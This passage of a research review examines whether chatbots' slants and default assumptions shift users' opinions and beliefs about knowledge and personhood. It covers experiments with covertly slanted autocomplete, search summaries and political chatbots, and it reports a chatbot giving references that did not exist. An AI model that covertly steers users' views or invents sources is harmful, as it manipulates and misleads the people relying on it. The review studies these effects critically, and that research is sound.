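A questionnaire about values wouldn't detect that distinction, because someone can value equality as much as before and yet stop thinking of it as obvious to all decent people in every age. Koltko-Rivera's scheme does include the question of whether truths hold for everybody. The evidence here can't show that ordinary chatbots have this effect, because it consists of people's own descriptions of a conversation that was meant to feel like a visit to another age. A study could look for the effect in ordinary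 chatbots by asking people both what they value and whether they think everyone should value it.

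## Whether users adopt a model's slant

A model's slant matters to users only if they come to share some of it. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving people one short session with a model and questioning them right afterwards. They measured the text people wrote, their opinions on an issue, their leaning towards a candidate or their willingness to buy a product. None of the researchers asked users what a person is, what exists or how people can know things, so the results concern opinions, not worldviews.

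In most of the experiments, researchers instructed the model to take a side, so the results show how a slanted model can affect its users. Only a few tested the model's default behavior, and the claim that ordinary chatbots pass on a worldview depends on those.

### A writing assistant with an opinion

The best-known early experiment used a writing assistant that suggests how to continue a half-finished sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a post in a mock online discussion, writing at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They chose a topic on which people have mixed but not entrenched views. About a third wrote without the assistant. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word or keep typing.

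Without telling participants, the researchers gave GPT-3 its slant by adding an instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for half of the assisted writers, why it is bad. When the instruction appeared only at the start, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers repeated it just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder, so its slant might fade as the writer's view becomes clear.

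Independent judges then rated each sentence. People who wrote alone argued in 28 per cent of their sentences that social media is good and in 38 per cent that it is bad. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The average opinion in each assisted group's posts differed from that in the posts written alone by a Cohen's d of about 0.5.

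In a survey after the writing task, 35 per cent of the people who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The slant therefore affected the opinions people gave in the survey, but less than half as strongly as it had affected their posts.

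Most participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with its side, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers, but this is unlikely to explain much, since only about 14 per cent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

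### How co-writing could change an opinion

One simple explanation is convenience, since paid participants want to finish and accepting a suggestion is quicker than composing a sentence. Jakesch and colleagues found that the fastest writers' posts showed the largest slant, about twice that of posts by people who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole. Convenience also explains only the posts, not why somebody would answer a later survey differently.

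People might also come to believe what they have written. Suppose the daughter with the job offer types "I've thought about the job and" in a message to her brother, and the assistant adds "I need to do what is right for me". If she accepts the words, she has said them to him as her own. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly by observing what they do, so she may conclude that this is her view. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same result because having written something one does not believe is uncomfortable, and changing the belief removes the discomfort.

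As evidence for this route, Jakesch and colleagues point out that the model strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions. This evidence is weak, because people more readily accept suggestions they already agree with. The researchers also didn't ask for opinions before the task, in case answering committed people to a position. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, but the assistant had slightly affected even those answers.

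The suggestions might also work as a social norm, if writers treat the assistant as a partner whose approval they want or take its words as the normal thing to say, but this proposed route has the least evidence. Most participants credited the assistant with expertise, including most of those it contradicted, but that could be a reason to trust its information as much as a reason to conform. The assistant had no name or personality, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

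Finally, the suggestions may have contained arguments that people hadn't thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the posts were as slanted in their first sentences as in their last, whereas arguments ought to convince people gradually. But the rated sentences included words that the model had supplied, so a slanted first sentence may show only that the writer had accepted a suggestion. It doesn't show when or why the writer's own opinion changed.

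#### Separating the routes

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested the role of information more directly in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. Others read the model's arguments as a list before writing without suggestions. A control group received neither.

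On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the control group. The suggestions also changed opinions more than the list did. The list contained the same arguments, so information alone can't explain the difference. That doesn't show that the framing was responsible, because the suggestions may have received more attention. A reader can skim a list in seconds, while suggestions appear one at a time, just when a writer is looking for something to say.

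About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions also shifted, so a shift does not require accepting the text. Because these people chose to refuse the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start. But many people who refuse arguments for standardised tests presumably dislike the tests, which should have hidden a shift in favour of the tests rather than produced one.

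Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the suggestions made people's writing more biased and that this must have contributed to the change in attitude. Besides dissonance and self-perception, she mentions "biased scanning", in which arguments for one side become easier to recall. This explanation fits the people who accepted no suggestions, because a writer who has only read a suggestion still has it in mind when answering the survey. She says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

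In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how much each person's opinions changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Participants' opinions shifted towards that slant, while the control group's did not change.

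Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when a participant began a sentence on the death penalty with "In my view", the model suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Someone could accept this legal argument without changing any assumption about free will or human nature, and the experiment did not measure such assumptions.

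### Whether warnings help

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her co-authors warned some participants before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The result surprised the researchers because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. It also shows that participants' failure to notice the slant was not the main reason it influenced them.

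Two other works from 2026 reach a more hopeful conclusion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people answered a question about economics on which misconceptions are common, then exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was wrong about certain samples, then classified more samples alone. Some kept making the AI's mistakes when working alone, which showed that they had adopted its bias. Warnings about AI error made this less likely.

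The results may differ because the three tasks leave a warned person with different options. Someone classifying tissue can look at the sample again, and someone arguing with ChatGPT can treat it as they would a partisan. A writer warned about autocomplete still has to finish the essay with the model's arguments already in mind, and perhaps in the text, and has no obvious way to remove their influence. This explanation fits all three results, but it is a guess, and experiments on opinions and on tissue samples may differ for other reasons.

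Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared next to each suggestion. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, according to Science News. Rating their opinions weeks earlier did not protect the participants in the second experiment, but a rating commits a person to much less than writing out reasons does.

### Slanted summaries and conversations

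People's opinions have also changed when they only read text that researchers had slanted. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. The table gives Cohen's d for each kind of summary compared with no summary. Negative numbers mean less favourable answers.

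| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Tests that combined both kinds of summary found an effect on attitudes, intentions and policy support. When tested separately, the summaries of harms reliably changed all three, while the summaries of benefits reliably changed only attitudes. However, a direct comparison of the two effects found no significant difference on any outcome, so these results don't show that the summaries of harms are more persuasive.

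The summary's presence mattered more than its position. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The summaries of benefits influenced attitudes most among people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI in general. This fits the idea that people rely on a summary when they have little other information. These outcomes are all opinions or plans about particular health issues.

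Users can question a model in conversation, which might make them harder to influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 299 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers used hidden instructions to create the slants, which they confirmed with the Political Compass Test.

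In one task, participants rated their support for obscure political topics before and after discussing them with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Two of the topics usually appeal to conservatives, including covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to these topics than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and members of both parties became less favourable after talking to the liberal model. On topics that usually appeal to liberals, the conservative model reduced support in both parties. Covenant marriage also raises the question of whether marriage is an agreement that two individuals may end, but the researchers asked participants only whether they supported it.

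In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, discussed it with the model and then revised it. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Almost half of the participants asked the model for its opinion in this task, so many were following advice they had requested.

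People who recognised the model's slant were influenced as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the slant or to know about AI.

Unexpectedly, the neutral model also made both Democrats and Republicans more favourable towards the topics that usually appeal to liberals. GPT-3.5 may have had a liberal slant by default that remained in the researchers' neutral version, or learning the facts may have been enough to change people's views. One of the topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against trade in illegally taken wildlife, and many people might approve of it once they learn what it does. All the participants talked to some version of the model, so the experiment can't distinguish a default slant from ordinary learning.

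### Default slants in prose and product summaries

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied a writing assistant that used GPT-4o. They considered telling the model to give American suggestions but found that it did so by default. When participants began to write about their favourite food, it first suggested pizza or sushi, and for their favourite festival it first suggested Christmas. It offered Indian suggestions once the writer gave an Indian context.

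The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. They wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some had the assistant and some wrote alone. The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 when both wrote alone and 0.54 when both had the assistant.

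The assistant moved Indians' texts towards Americans' unassisted writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' texts towards Indians' unassisted writing (d = 0.12). A simple program guessed the writer's country correctly for 90.6 per cent of unassisted texts and 83.5 per cent of assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, although they contained few references to food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

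These numbers are less dramatic than they look. The assistant supplied about 53 per cent of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42 per cent in the Americans', and two texts will resemble each other when the same model wrote about half of each. The researchers also compared every Indian with every American, which produced 2,784 pairs from only 53 unassisted writers, and analysed the pairs as if they were independent. This makes the results seem more certain than they are.

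In a close reading of the texts, Agarwal and colleagues found that one participant who wrote alone about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who had the assistant, wrote about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and joyous celebrations. The default comes close to an ontological assumption, because the goddess is part of the festival in one text and absent from the other. But different people wrote the two texts, and the second writer may also worship Laxmi at Diwali.

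The experiment measured how the assistant affected participants' writing, but not whether it changed their beliefs. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values after writing, but the researchers used it only to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, and did not compare the values of people who had used the assistant with those of people who hadn't. The topics participants chose give only weak evidence of a change in preferences. For example, when writing about a public figure, Indians chose an Indian in 44 per cent of texts written with the assistant and 54 per cent of those written without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance among 60 people. In the experiment on social media, the effect on people's posts was more than twice the effect on their later opinions, so a change in what people write is a poor measure of how much their opinions have changed.

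AI-assisted prose can affect readers even if the writers' own beliefs don't change. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of distortion, in which readers form a different impression of a writer and the writer's opinions because the writer used AI. Someone who knows Diwali only from AI-assisted texts could come to think the festival has no goddess.

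Models can also introduce a slant when they summarise. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study of six models in which 26.5 per cent of the summaries changed the sentiment of the original product reviews. The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews or summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals. This difference of 32 percentage points means that readers of the summaries were about 60 per cent more likely to say they would buy, not 32 per cent as the university states.

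The slant in these summaries came from the models, but the researchers picked examples in which it was extreme, such as a negative review that became positive. About three quarters of all the summaries did not change the sentiment, so the average effect must be much smaller. The result also has little to do with assumptions, because the summaries gave readers wrong information. A person who reads that reviewers liked a headlamp, when they disliked it, can reasonably want the headlamp.

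### Default slants in political conversations

The daughter's chatbot has no instructions to persuade her of anything. The closest political equivalent is a conversation in which the model discusses an issue without instructions to take a side, and two experiments on such conversations produced conflicting results.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, began by measuring the models' slant. In a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 16 of 18 models chose Biden in all 100 attempts, and the other two chose him in most. Two of three base models chose him less often than their post-trained versions did. The researchers then had 695 registered American voters each discuss the candidates' policies in five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the two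 candidates before and after the conversation.

Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Among participants who started at exactly 50, it rose to 54.2, and among Trump supporters it rose from 8.1 to 10.6. Among Biden supporters it stayed at about 93, partly because many had already given him all 100 points. Potter and colleagues emphasise that his lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent. They count everyone above 50 as a Biden voter, so a move from 50 to 51 adds as much to the lead as a move from 50 to 90.

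To check that the conversations had caused the change, the researchers compared these participants with 240 people who wrote down their own thoughts about the candidates without an AI. Depending on the model, the conversations raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points more than writing did. This is evidence that talking to the models changed people's support, but weaker evidence that the models' slant was the reason. The control group received no new information, and an even-handed conversation might also have moved people.

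GPT-4 had the largest effect relative to the control group, although its replies favoured Biden least and Llama 3's favoured him most. If the slant were responsible, Llama 3 should have had the largest effect, but the differences between the models are small enough to be due to chance. Among undecided participants, the effects did follow the order of slant, with Llama 3 moving people most. Among Trump supporters, Claude and GPT-4 moved people more than Llama 3 did, and some participants who objected to the slant moved further towards Trump. A model's slant can therefore put off users who disagree with it, at least when they can see it.

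*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. In a randomised experiment, voters discussed a policy issue with a model that either had been instructed to argue for one side or had no such instruction. Across all conversations, participants moved towards the model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. This effect came entirely from the instructed models, which moved attitudes over ten points more than the uninstructed ones. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would matter.

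This is the most direct evidence against the claim that defaults change users' opinions. It is more informative than an ordinary null result, because a small or imprecise experiment could not have excluded effects of that size. It does not contradict all of *Hidden Persuaders*, because leaning towards a candidate is different from agreeing with a policy. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that a model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. Almost all the models tested in *Hidden Persuaders* favoured the same candidate every time, whereas a model's defaults on policy may pull users in different directions on different topics.

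The default effect that Shu and colleagues found with history summaries was small and uncertain, and falls between these two results. In a single session, default slants have changed political opinions by at most a few points out of 100, and they had no measurable effect in the experiment best designed to detect such a change. Instructed slants have regularly had larger effects. The experiments with default slants used conversations and texts about politics, where people expect bias and often have opinions to defend. People have less reason to look for bias in a reply about a job and two ageing parents.

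## Assumptions about knowledge and about what exists

Even the answer to a nonpolitical question can imply a position on what counts as knowledge. Suppose a man's grandmother always told him that their village was named after a spring that has since dried up, and he asks a chatbot whether the story is true. The reply could rest on any of four assumptions about knowledge.

### What an answer can presuppose about knowledge

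**An AI system can imply that a question has only one answer.** Asked how a village got its name, it might reply, "The village takes its name from a medieval landowner." It is reasonable to look for a single answer here, because a name has one history. But local historians may disagree about that history, and the user couldn't tell this from the reply. If the user had asked which event in the village's past mattered most, there might not be a single answer at all.

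*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, argues that the design of chatbots encourages this assumption. A search engine lists competing pages and shows where each comes from, whereas a chatbot merges its material into one authoritative response. Students interviewed for *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024) noticed the difference, and one complained of not knowing which sources ChatGPT's information came from. But people don't always compare sources when they search. Another student opened the first link because they saw it as Google's recommendation. Many chatbots now also link to web pages, which makes the difference smaller.

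An AI system that answers "No document mentions a spring, so this is probably a folk tale" assumes that **written sources outrank tradition and experience**. It counts the lack of a written record as evidence against a grandmother's account, although villagers seldom wrote down where they fetched their water. It is unclear how often models rank sources this way, since the eight that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed disagreed on whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge.

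**AI systems can imply that a description has no standpoint.** "It is a small, remote village of little historical importance" depends on a standpoint, since a place is remote from somewhere and important to somebody, but it reads as a neutral description. People in the village might call the city remote. A description can also reflect the standpoint of a period. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, warn that models trained mainly on contemporary text may flatten or misrepresent the concepts of earlier times. An AI system that calls an old village custom "superstition" applies a modern category without saying so.

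The wording of an AI system's answer can pass on an assumption about how sure one may be. "The village was founded in 1134" may rest only on the fact that the oldest surviving document to mention the village dates from that year. "The earliest surviving mention is from 1134, but the village may be older" reports the same evidence with less certainty. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that finished answers, with no trace of doubt, conflict or evidence, leave users passive. It uses the term "epistemia" for plausible wording taking the place of checking. The paper argues that such answers affect people this way but does not measure the effect.

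These assumptions did not begin with chatbots, since an old encyclopaedia could contain all four sentences. But an encyclopaedia could not have replied to what the man's grandmother told him.

### How wide a range of claims models make

If models drew on only a few accounts of each topic, users would have more reason to think there is only one. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of claims in the output of 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, about each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. A language model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning.

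To score each model on each topic, the researchers used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of all claims in group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70 per cent of its output and the other three make up 10 per cent each, D drops to about 2.6. A model therefore can't score highly by repeating one claim and occasionally mentioning others.

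Newer models mostly made a wider range of claims than older ones, although Alibaba's Qwen models were an exception. This counts against the fear that the range of claims models make is steadily narrowing. But every model scored lower for diversity than the top 40 Google results for the topic. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, while the web pages averaged 3,110, about 19 per cent more. The true gap is probably larger, because the 40 pages contained a smaller share of the claims a search could find than the models' responses did of the claims the models could produce.

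Giving a model search results along with the request raised the diversity of its output from an estimated average of about 940 to nearly 1,600. That benefit may shrink if AI-written pages fill the web. Larger models produced less diverse output than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

These scores describe 200 responses taken together, but the man with the question about his village reads only one. A model could cover many accounts across all its responses and still give each user a single confident version. The responses are compared with 40 web pages, which hardly anybody would read either. Invented claims would also raise a model's diversity score, and Wright and colleagues advise considering diversity alongside factuality.

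To see whose knowledge the claims reflected, they also compared the models' claims on topics tied to eight countries, such as historical events and public figures, with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and didn't match the local ones significantly more for any. The requests were in English, so requests in the local language might produce different results. All these findings concern factual claims in models' output, and don't show what a model presupposes about knowledge or what its users come to believe.

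### Trees and human beings

Haghighi and colleagues looked for assumptions about what exists. Besides the prompts described earlier, they asked GPT-4o in Persian for a picture of a tree, and that tree had no roots either. They consider the missing roots important because trees use them to exchange water, carbon and nitrogen with fungi and other trees. Someone who pictures a tree as a trunk with branches may overlook that network.

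A simpler explanation for the pictures is that artists usually draw what a person standing in front of a tree would see, so the missing roots may reflect a convention of drawing rather than an assumption about trees. Telling a model that everything is connected also comes close to asking for roots. The example works better as an illustration of how a default can limit what people think of. Haghighi and colleagues give a more practical example from therapy, where a system that assumes people heal individually might never suggest healing as a community or through a spiritual tradition.

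#### Fourteen questions to four chatbots

In their main exercise with chatbots, the researchers asked the same 14 questions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. They had developed the questions in an open-ended conversation with GPT-3.5.

| Questions | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1: What is an ontology? | GPT-3.5 gave the meaning from computer science and the others the one from Western philosophy. None mentioned that different peoples may have different ontologies. |
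| 2–6: What ontology does the chatbot exist in, and what assumptions underlie its beliefs, its training data and its answers? | Copilot mostly declined to answer. Bard replied that its data and algorithms inevitably lead to some stance. GPT-4 suggested several that might dominate its data, including one centred on human beings. |
| 7–8: What stance would a person form who had memorised all the training text? | The suggestions included dualism, idealism and empiricism. No chatbot brought up a non-Western philosophy. |
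| 9: What about stances outside Western philosophy? | Bard named Taoism and the Māori concept of whakapapa, among others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mixed specific traditions with broad labels. Copilot offered arguments for the existence of God. |
| 10: Can the chatbot state in which ontology an answer is valid? | Three replied that they could. GPT-4 warned that such assumptions are hard to extract and might confuse general readers. |
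| 11–12: What is a human, and what defines one? | All four described a biological individual. |
| 13–14: In which ontology is this view valid, and which ones reject it? | The chatbots mostly named Western schools as the view's home. Bard and GPT-4 needed further prompting before they considered non-Western objections to it. |

The chatbots' answers about human beings show their assumptions most clearly. Bard and GPT-4 both offered several definitions, including biological and cultural ones, and Bard said that no single definition is accepted by all cultures. But Haghighi and colleagues found that every definition began with a separate biological individual and then described that individual from a different angle. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when the researchers asked it to consider non-Western philosophies. This default is more striking because the question about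 humans came after ten about ontology, which should have prompted the chatbots to mention alternatives.

The chatbots also sorted philosophies unevenly. They divided Western thought into traditions such as individualism, humanism and rationalism, and rarely labelled these "Western". They often grouped other traditions under broad labels such as "Indigenous ontologies" and "African ontologies". This could give readers the impression that Western views are philosophy, while other views are the beliefs of particular peoples. However, Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth mother of the Akan people of West Africa, and Bard added that Indigenous peoples share no single view of what a human is.

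The researchers present this analysis as exploratory, although Stanford HAI calls it systematic. They asked each chatbot each question once and interpreted the answers themselves, so another run or another reader might have produced somewhat different results.

Companies have also replaced all four chatbots, so the answers can't show how current models would respond. The newer models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed all described people as interdependent, but this isn't necessarily a change, because separate individuals can depend on one another. To find out whether the answers have changed, researchers would have to ask current models many times what a human is.

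#### Simulated people

Assumptions can also enter through the software that developers build around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a 2023 project by Joon Sung Park and others in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. Each character starts from a paragraph about their name, job, personality and relationships. The software stores what happens to them and later retrieves memories based on how recent, important and relevant to the present situation they are. The language model rates importance. In the developers' example, a break-up scores high and breakfast in one's room scores low.

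Two or three times a day, the software condenses a character's memories into general conclusions, a step its developers call reflection. Dreams and visions never enter the record, although many traditions take them seriously. Each character has only their own memories, so a family or a place cannot hold one. If a user sets fire to a character's stove, the character reacts, but the paragraph that defines them stays the same. The design therefore treats a person as a self-contained individual with a fixed core who processes their own experiences.

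The developers tested whether the characters behaved believably, and judges rated the full version above human workers who played the same roles. Haghighi and colleagues suspect that the test rewarded a narrow idea of human behaviour, though they suggest that the workers may have done badly because they had to work within the software's constraints. They concede that limits on memory and computing power may explain some of the design. A survey that questioned only the underlying model would miss these assumptions, whatever the reason for them.

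Haghighi told Stanford HAI that AI development risks turning dominant assumptions into universal truths and constraining people's imagination for generations. Her evidence for this prediction comes from model output and the design of one simulation. The researchers did not test any users.

### Whether ranking sources is a worldview

Many teachers would reject the complaint about written and scientific sources. They could reply that a chatbot that prefers a clinical trial to an anecdote does what a good school does, and that this preference is not parochial. Research on education offers them some support. *An exploratory study of topic-specific variation in epistemic beliefs among psychology students* (2026) distinguishes three attitudes to knowledge. Absolutism holds that knowledge is certain and that there is one correct answer. Multiplism holds that several answers are possible and that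 the choice is a matter of opinion. Evaluativism holds that people should justify claims by weighing the evidence, which the study counts among the core aims of teaching psychology. From this point of view, a chatbot that treated all sources as equal would be teaching multiplism.

The reply is convincing for questions that evidence can settle. If the man's grandmother also recommends a bitter tea for high blood pressure, a trial is a better guide than her experience, because it compares people who drank the tea with people who didn't. That advantage doesn't depend on which country the trial took place in or where people drink the tea.

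It is less convincing when a source's reliability is judged by its type. The grandmother knows little about blood pressure, but she may have heard about the spring from people who drew water there. Someone who weighs evidence well asks what each source was in a position to know, and the grandmother could know more about the spring than a clerk who recorded the village for tax purposes. Always trusting documents over people therefore fails the evaluativist's own standard of weighing evidence well.

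Models don't necessarily rank sources by reliability, and their output depends heavily on what is common in their training text. The tilt towards English that Wright and colleagues found is hard to justify on grounds of reliability, since an English article about another country's history isn't generally more reliable than one in that country's language.

The defence also doesn't cover the assumptions that Haghighi and colleagues identified. Representing a tree without roots, or a human being as a self-contained unit, is no more scientific than the alternatives, since botanists study roots and biologists study the gut microbes that affect the human body. No source could settle whether the daughter with the job offer is first of all an individual, so a chatbot that treats her that way isn't ranking sources.

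Finally, teaching somebody to weigh evidence involves showing how to do it. If the chatbot tells the man, "I found no written record of a spring, but few records from that time mention water sources, so your grandmother's account may be the best evidence there is," he can see how it reached its conclusion and could use the same reasoning elsewhere. "This is probably a folk tale" would give him only the conclusion.

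### Expressed certainty and reliance

Kidd and Birhane expected confident chatbots to produce stronger beliefs. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea in an experiment with 404 participants. They answered medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, though this alone doesn't show that the two kinds of hedge work differently.

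This randomised experiment is good evidence that expressed certainty changes how much people rely on an answer. The evidence on sources is less direct. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. It often gave no sources, but participants asked for them more often after seeing examples of how to do so. Those who checked the sources could often avoid relying on a wrong answer. One participant accepted a calculation based on the wrong size for a Go board, then corrected it after checking the sources. Another lost confidence in an answer when some of its links didn't open or didn't contain the relevant information. But people who choose to check sources may be more careful in general.

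Some users become more sceptical with experience. A computer science student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but then he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. A language student came to think that its text sounded good but had little substance. A few interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but if they are common, exposure to confident answers could lead some people to doubt them.

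Reliance and trust concern a particular answer or tool. Someone can follow a chatbot's confident advice about a medicine and still believe that medical knowledge changes and that experts disagree. Researchers have to ask people about knowledge itself to find out whether chatbots alter these broader beliefs.

### Users' own beliefs about knowledge

Psychologists have questionnaires that measure people's beliefs about knowledge, but studies of AI have mostly used them to find out who uses chatbots and how. In *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning*, Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar (2026) compared the beliefs of 1,048 American physics students with the kind of chatbot they wanted. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether scientific knowledge is fixed and whether success in science depends on effort or inborn ability. A higher score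 meant beliefs closer to those of experts.

About 52 per cent of the students wanted a chatbot that guides them first and gives the answer if they are still stuck, 40 per cent wanted direct answers, and 8 per cent wanted only guidance. Those who preferred the combination scored 69.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 67.9 for those who preferred direct answers. The students' preferences accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Even a clear difference would not have shown that chatbots affect beliefs, because students who see knowledge as a set of fixed facts may prefer a chatbot that supplies them.

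The earlier studies that Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar summarise have the same limitation. They are correlational, and they treat beliefs about knowledge as a possible reason for using AI rather than a result of it. One found no significant correlation between these beliefs and AI use. In another, people who relied more on authority for knowledge were more familiar with AI, and greater familiarity predicted more frequent use.

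The experiment in *ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info* also examines how students' beliefs about knowledge affect how they use correct and incorrect information from ChatGPT in their writing. *Almighty ChatGPT?* (2026) studies how gifted secondary school students come to think that AI knows everything. A student could hold this belief about AI while thinking that human knowledge is uncertain, or give it up without changing their views about knowledge.

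No one appears to have tested whether using chatbots changes people's beliefs about knowledge. Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar leave the effects of sustained use to future research, and Marah, comparing Burundi and Sierra Leone in *ChatGPT and epistemic dependency in African higher education*, notes that researchers have paid the question little attention.

Researchers could test whether chatbots change students' beliefs about knowledge by measuring those beliefs before and after a term of chatbot use. Klopp, Krause-Wichmann and Stark (2023), in *Profiles of epistemological beliefs, knowledge about explanation norms, and explanation skills*, measured such beliefs in 108 students before and after training in how to construct scientific explanations. In a chatbot study, researchers could randomly assign some students to a chatbot that gives one finished answer and others to one that supplies the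 same facts but also shows where sources disagree and how strong the evidence is. A third group would work without a chatbot, since students' beliefs may change over a term of teaching anyway.

To test whether a chatbot changes its users' beliefs about knowledge, researchers would have to ask about the same topic each time. In *An exploratory study of topic-specific variation in epistemic beliefs among psychology students*, 480 first-year students each read conflicting accounts of two of three topics: depression, schizophrenia and how children learn language. They leaned more towards absolutism on schizophrenia than on depression, by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 12, possibly because they saw schizophrenia as a matter of biological fact. If researchers asked about depression in September and schizophrenia in December, they could find a shift towards absolutism even if the chatbot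 had no effect.

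## Assumptions about human agency

Suppose the woman with the job offer writes, "I can't decide. Just tell me what to do." A chatbot could reply, "It's your decision, but I would stay near your parents." The opening words assume that the decision is hers, but the rest of the reply recommends that she put her family first. If she then stays without thinking it over, she has decided less for herself than she would have alone.

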